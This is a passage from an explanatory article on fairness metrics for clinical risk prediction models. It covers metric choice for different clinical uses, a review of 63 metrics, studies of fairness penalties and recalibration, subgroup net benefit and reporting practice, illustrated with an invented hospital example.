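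These calculations are for evaluating a finished model, but having too few patients during development also affects how well the model estimates risk. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes how to plan the size of the development dataset for models that predict when an event will happen. In its breast cancer example, an earlier method, which aims for reliable predictions across the population, requires at least 355 women. Precise estimates for individuals may require considerably more.

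A new method starts from the expected mix of patients, the overall risk and a simple version of the model. It then calculates how uncertain each person's predicted risk would be at a given sample size, and how likely the model would be to put them on the wrong side of the decision threshold. Researchers can compare these results between subgroups, such as women before and after menopause, and recruit more patients if one group's predictions are too uncertain.

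*Beyond Sarcopenia*, a 2026 study of recovery after COVID-19 in Colombia, had only 130 participants. The researchers refitted their model on 500 resamples of these participants, and 39 of them changed between flagged and unflagged in more than a fifth of the refits. The usual confidence intervals for the three metrics treat the model as fixed, so they leave out this instability. A hospital that retrains a model on a small dataset could therefore find a different disparity even if it tested both versions on the same patients.

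## Choosing a metric for a clinical decision, and adjusting a model to satisfy it

Which gap between groups matters most depends on what happens to patients after the model flags them or leaves them unflagged. *The ethics of data mining in healthcare* describes the selection of a fairness metric as a policy choice, because the trade-offs in critical-care triage differ from those in screening. Suppose the invented hospital could use its model in three ways, with the same errors each time.

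### Three uses of the same model

In the first use, a nurse phones every flagged patient and offers help with medication or transport. An unnecessary call takes a few minutes, whereas a patient whom the model misses goes without help. The hospital should therefore compare missed-case rates, which are 30% in the comparison group and 20% in the reference group. Equal opportunity ratio is the most suitable of the three metrics, although the gap looks smaller in its value of 0.875 than in the missed-case ratio of 1.5. If the nurse can make only a fixed number of calls, each false alarm also uses up a call that another patient may need. The hospital should then also check the positive predictive values, which are almost equal here at about 47%.

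In the second use, every flagged patient has a biopsy. Matos and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer, where doctors may refer men with a raised blood test for biopsy although only a small proportion have high-grade cancer. A false alarm puts a healthy patient through an invasive procedure, and this is twice as likely for healthy patients in the comparison group as for those in the other group (20% against 10%). None of the three metrics shows this difference. The equal opportunity ratio leaves out healthy patients, the false omission rate ratio responds only weakly to false alarms, and the average odds difference lets the gaps in true and false positive rates cancel. The hospital needs the ratio of false positive rates alongside the ratio of missed-case rates.

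The decision threshold indicates how to weigh the two gaps. If the comparison group had the reference group's error rates, the model would miss 20 fewer cases in that group and give 80 fewer false alarms. At a 10% threshold, nine false alarms count as much as one missed case, so the 80 false alarms equal about nine missed cases, and the gap in missed cases is more serious. If the same errors came from a 20% threshold, where four false alarms count as much as one missed case, the two gaps would be equally serious.

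In the third use, an emergency department sends unflagged patients home without further tests. The most relevant metric for these patients is the false omission rate (FOR), which is 8.6% in the comparison group and 2.4% in the reference group. The false omission rate ratio of 3.56 shows a danger that the other two metrics do not. But a ratio of 1 would not make the policy safe, since both groups could have an FOR of 8%, which is far too high. The hospital should also set a maximum FOR and check each group against it. With a limit of 3%, only the reference group would pass. Matos and colleagues make a similar argument about fairness in general, preferring a minimum acceptable performance for every group to parity regardless of the consequences.

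### Verdicts from a review of 63 metrics

Matos and colleagues collected 63 metrics, only 19 of them designed for health care, from 42 papers published up to 2024. They recommend some of the metrics under certain conditions, advise caution with others and consider the rest inadvisable. Their review covers average odds difference by name but has only near matches for equal opportunity ratio and false omission rate ratio.

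| Metric | Nearest match in the review | Verdict | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average odds difference | Average odds difference | Inadvisable, though widely used | It is unclear how to combine the two rates, and the word "odds" misleads |
| Equal opportunity ratio | Equal opportunity difference | Use with caution, together with the false positive gap | The threshold is often arbitrary, and the true positive rate (TPR) is improper on its own |
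| Equal opportunity ratio | Recall disparity ratio | Inadvisable | Too complex, hard to interpret and little studied |
| False omission rate ratio | Negative predictive value difference | Use with caution, together with the positive predictive value gap | The threshold is often arbitrary, and the predictive value is improper on its own |

A performance measure is "proper" if only the correct model can achieve the best expected score. The true positive rate (TPR) is improper because a model that flags every patient also achieves a perfect score, so the review recommends reporting the false positive gap as well.

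The review also rates equalized odds as inadvisable, on the grounds that combining the TPR and the false positive rate (FPR) makes the result hard to interpret. This objection fits average odds difference better than equalized odds, which keeps the two rates separate. The criticism that recall ratios are too complex is also debatable, since dividing one TPR by another is no more complex than subtracting them. It is more convincing for the more elaborate measures that the review groups with the ratio, such as an entropy index.

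The conclusion about the negative predictive value difference does not automatically apply to the false omission rate ratio. For the invented model, the difference is 6 percentage points and the ratio is 3.56, so whether the model passes could depend on which metric is used.

In their review, Matos and colleagues favour metrics that include parity in AUROC, provided that evaluators also check calibration, and subgroup net benefit, which estimates how much good a model does for each group. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it. Their verdicts are qualitative judgements; they did not test the metrics on data, and they call for simulations and real-world studies to do so.

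### How many developers report a fairness metric

In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked at 23 prominent papers on cardiovascular models and 22 on COVID-19 models. None reported a fairness metric. The researchers had expected the COVID-19 papers to do better, because the pandemic began after fairness metrics had become an active research topic.

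The 45 papers were selected by citations and journal impact factor from searches in November 2023. The results therefore describe influential papers on cardiovascular disease and COVID-19, and do not cover the fairness audits of 2025 and 2026. Some of the papers compared AUROC by sex or race without calling it a fairness metric. Only 14 of the cardiovascular papers and 10 of the COVID-19 papers had data on race or ethnicity, so the rest could not have compared racial groups.

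Researchers who assess fairness mostly compare error rates or accuracy. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), a review of clinical studies, found 184 that used such metrics and only nine that considered calibration. Developers who adjust a model to close a gap in error rates can damage its calibration, and they won't notice if they don't check it.

### Closing the gaps

In the disease-frequency example, the hospital could equalise the accurate model's error rates at the 10% threshold by withholding the flag from 200 of the 300 comparison patients who have a 20% risk, even though that risk is above the threshold.

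| | Reference group | Comparison group before | Comparison group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 70% | 90% | 70% |
| FPR | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Missed cases | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| FOR | 4% | 4% | 8.6% |

The average odds difference is now 0 and the equal opportunity ratio is 1, but the hospital misses 40 more comparison patients with the outcome and gives 160 fewer healthy ones a false alarm. At a 10% threshold, 160 false alarms count as much as about 18 missed cases. The comparison group is therefore worse off and the reference group gains nothing, which critics call "levelling down".

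Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested how often something similar happens with real records. They used data on 198,644 hospital patients at Stanford, about 8.1 million people in a US insurance database and 26,170 intensive care patients in Boston. Their neural networks predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. Ordinary training minimises prediction error, to which they added a penalty that grew with the difference between groups' predictions. They tried ten penalty strengths in 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic.

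With few exceptions, stronger penalties for violating equalized odds or equal opportunity made predictions worse for every group. Calibration within groups generally worsened too. In one case, the strongest penalty widened the gap between men and women that it was meant to close. Penalising differences in predictions regardless of outcome had more varied effects, and raised the AUROC for Black patients in the Stanford readmission model from 0.66 to 0.69. The researchers acknowledge that penalties may exaggerate the trade-off, and that methods that set a firm limit on the gap might do less damage.

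The same three researchers and a colleague then compared two corrections to models of ten-year cardiovascular risk. US guidelines used risk thresholds of 7.5% and 20% to guide statin treatment. The data covered 25,619 people from six heart studies, divided into Black and non-Black men and women. Training for equalized odds reduced the standard deviation of the four groups' false positive rates at the 7.5% threshold from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points. But people to whom this model assigned a 20% risk had an actual risk of about 44%, so a doctor following the guideline would have applied the upper threshold far too late.

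The other correction, recalibrating the model separately for each group, had the opposite effect. At the 7.5% threshold, it brought predicted risks close to actual risks, but raised the standard deviation of the missed-case rates from 2.0 to 3.8 points. It did not work well at the 20% threshold, possibly because few people had such high risks.

Neither result shows which model would do patients more good. For that, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, turned to net benefit, which puts correct flags and false alarms on one scale. For a decision threshold *t* and *N* patients,

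net benefit = [TP − *t*/(1 − *t*) × FP] / *N*

The researchers used a version of this measure that assumed statins prevent 27.5% of cardiovascular events. They built the models from insurance records of people aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin use. They compared ordinary training on all patients with separate models for each group, penalties for unequal performance, and methods that focus on the group with the worst results.

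No alternative to ordinary training consistently gave the groups more net benefit. Some produced small improvements, but these came from better calibration and disappeared once the researchers corrected each model's threshold for miscalibration. A weak penalty for violating equalized odds did little harm. Strong penalties reduced net benefit in every group, mainly because the predicted risks no longer matched the real ones. Correcting the thresholds recovered most of the lost net benefit but also brought back the differences in error rates between groups.

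These three studies come from overlapping teams at Stanford, and two of them concern the same treatment decision, so they are not fully independent evidence. The net benefit study assumes that records are equally accurate for all groups, that no shortage limits treatment, and that treatment at a given risk is equally worthwhile for everyone. In the more recent opioid-treatment study, separate thresholds by race often had a levelling-down effect, which supports the same conclusion with different data.

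*Optimizing for the decision not the prediction* (Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues, 2026) proposes a smooth approximation of net benefit that a model can be trained to maximise directly at a chosen threshold. The objective is the value of the decision rather than equality between groups, so an evaluator would still need to check which groups benefit.

### What calibration can miss

If the recorded outcomes are trustworthy and missing a case has serious consequences, a higher missed-case rate harms the patients concerned, whatever its statistical cause. A calibration check may not reveal this harm. Suppose the hospital had no useful information about the 1,000 comparison patients and gave each a risk of 20%. The model would be perfectly calibrated for the group, because 200 of them have the outcome. At a 30% threshold it would miss all 200, whereas the accurate model would find 120.

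A milder version of this problem appeared in the Stanford readmission model before any penalty was applied. Average predicted risks were within one percentage point of the observed rates in every racial group, but the AUROC was 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.78 for Asian patients. The model was therefore worst at distinguishing Black patients who would return to hospital from those who would not. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of their own approach, that calibration can mislead when a model predicts poorly for some groups.

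Error gaps and miscalibration can also occur together. *Beyond Traditional Risk Scores* describes a study of 109,490 patients in which models of ten-year cardiovascular risk had lower TPRs for women and tended to underestimate their risk. Correcting these underestimates would also reduce the number of missed cases among women.

A gap in error rates between groups is a good reason to investigate a model, even if it is a poor target for training. If the predicted risks for one group are too low, the hospital can recalibrate the model. If the predicted risks are right on average but the AUROC is lower in one group, better tests or more data might help that group without harming another. The AUROC also depends on the mix of patients, so a low value does not prove that better prediction is possible. If calibration and AUROC are similar across groups, a likely explanation for the gap is infra-marginality,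 meaning that error rates differ because the groups have different distributions of risk. Forcing the error rates to match will then probably do more harm than good.

### Subgroup net benefit

Ordinary net benefit is difficult to compare between groups. At a 10% threshold, the invented model has a net benefit of (800 − 900/9)/10,000 = 0.070 in the reference group and (140 − 160/9)/1,000 = 0.122 in the comparison group. The value is higher in the comparison group because a larger share of its patients have the condition, even though the model is less accurate for them. Flagging nobody would give a net benefit of 0 in both groups, although the share of patients left with an untreated condition would be twice as large in the comparison group.

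Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, address this by adding the base rate:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the effectiveness of the treatment given to flagged patients. It is 0 for a useless treatment and 1 for one that makes a patient with the outcome as well off as a patient without it. The researchers suggest setting λ to the relative risk reduction found in trials. A group scores 1 if nobody in it has the outcome, and 0 if everyone has it and goes untreated.

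The table applies the formula to the invented hospital, with a 10% threshold and a treatment that halves the risk (λ = 0.5).

| Policy | Reference group | Comparison group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| Flag everyone | 0.900 | 0.856 | 0.044 |
| Use the invented model | 0.935 | 0.861 | 0.074 |
| Use a model with the reference group's error rates in both groups | 0.935 | 0.876 | 0.059 |

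Compared with flagging nobody, the model helps both groups and narrows the gap between them. But flagging everyone in the comparison group would achieve nearly all of that group's gain. Compared with the better of those two policies in each group, the model adds 0.035 in the reference group and only 0.006 in the comparison group. If the model were as accurate in the comparison group as in the reference group, it would add another 0.014 for comparison patients (bottom row).

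Flagging everyone gives the smallest gap, but only because the reference group loses the benefit it had gained from the model. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues therefore recommend raising the worst-off group's score rather than simply narrowing the gap.

They tried the measure on 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a large health research database, with models that predict type 2 diabetes within five years. They assumed that people with a predicted risk above 15% would join a prevention programme that cuts the risk by 58%. The figures are subgroup net benefit multiplied by 10,000.

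| Group | Nobody treated | Model that includes ethnicity |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 |

The model narrowed the gap by 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). A version without ethnicity underestimated Asian patients' risk, and their score was 32 lower than with the version that included ethnicity.

Their other example is lung cancer screening when only 3% of people can have a scan. Choosing thresholds to favour the most deprived fifth of the population could raise that group's score by up to 4.2 per 10,000, while lowering the score for the whole population by at most 0.8 per 10,000. The measure does not determine whether that is worthwhile, which is a moral question.

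Subgroup net benefit has its own weaknesses. In the diabetes example, most of the remaining gap reflects differences in how common the disease is, so the score depends more on the groups' health than on the model. The result also depends on λ. If the invented hospital's treatment cut risk by only 20%, its model would narrow the gap from 0.100 to 0.090 instead of 0.074. Under-recorded disease makes a group look healthier than it is, which raises its score. Small groups are a problem too, since only 2.1% of the people in the diabetes example were Asian. Matos and colleagues recommend the measure where it has a clear clinical rationale, but want more empirical evaluation.

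### What a usable report contains

Readers can calculate all three metrics, and most of the alternatives, from a few pieces of information:

- **The four counts for each group.** True positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives let readers check every rate and choose a different metric if their decision calls for it.
- **The decision threshold and the reason for it.** Results at other reasonable thresholds are useful too. Markus (2025), for example, plots the gaps in error rates between women and men across thresholds for models of readmission and dementia.
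- **The positive outcome and the direction of each comparison.** Without these, a reader could not have noticed that the Mount Sinai study's ratios for Black and White patients seem to be inverted.
- **Confidence intervals.** Matos and colleagues found that papers rarely report them for fairness metrics, although group sizes often differ greatly.
- **Base rates, and how the outcomes were recorded.** The base rate is what exposed the impossible false omission rates in the HIV clinic study. Readers also need to know whether unflagged patients had the same chance of a diagnosis as flagged ones.

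For the invented hospital, the main results would fit into a short paragraph:

At a 10% threshold, the model missed 60 of the 200 comparison patients who had the outcome and 200 of the 1,000 reference patients who did. The equal opportunity ratio, which is the comparison group's true positive rate divided by the reference group's, was 0.875 (95% interval 0.80 to 0.96). The model wrongly flagged 160 of the 800 comparison patients without the outcome and 900 of the 9,000 such reference patients. Among unflagged patients, 60 of 700 in the comparison group and 200 of 8,300 in the reference group had the outcome, a false omission rate ratio of 3.56 (2.7 to 4.7).

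The hospital should also date the results and repeat the evaluation while the model is in use. Matos and colleagues describe a model that predicts pneumonia after surgery in US veterans. The gap in its accuracy between Black and White patients grew over a ten-year evaluation.
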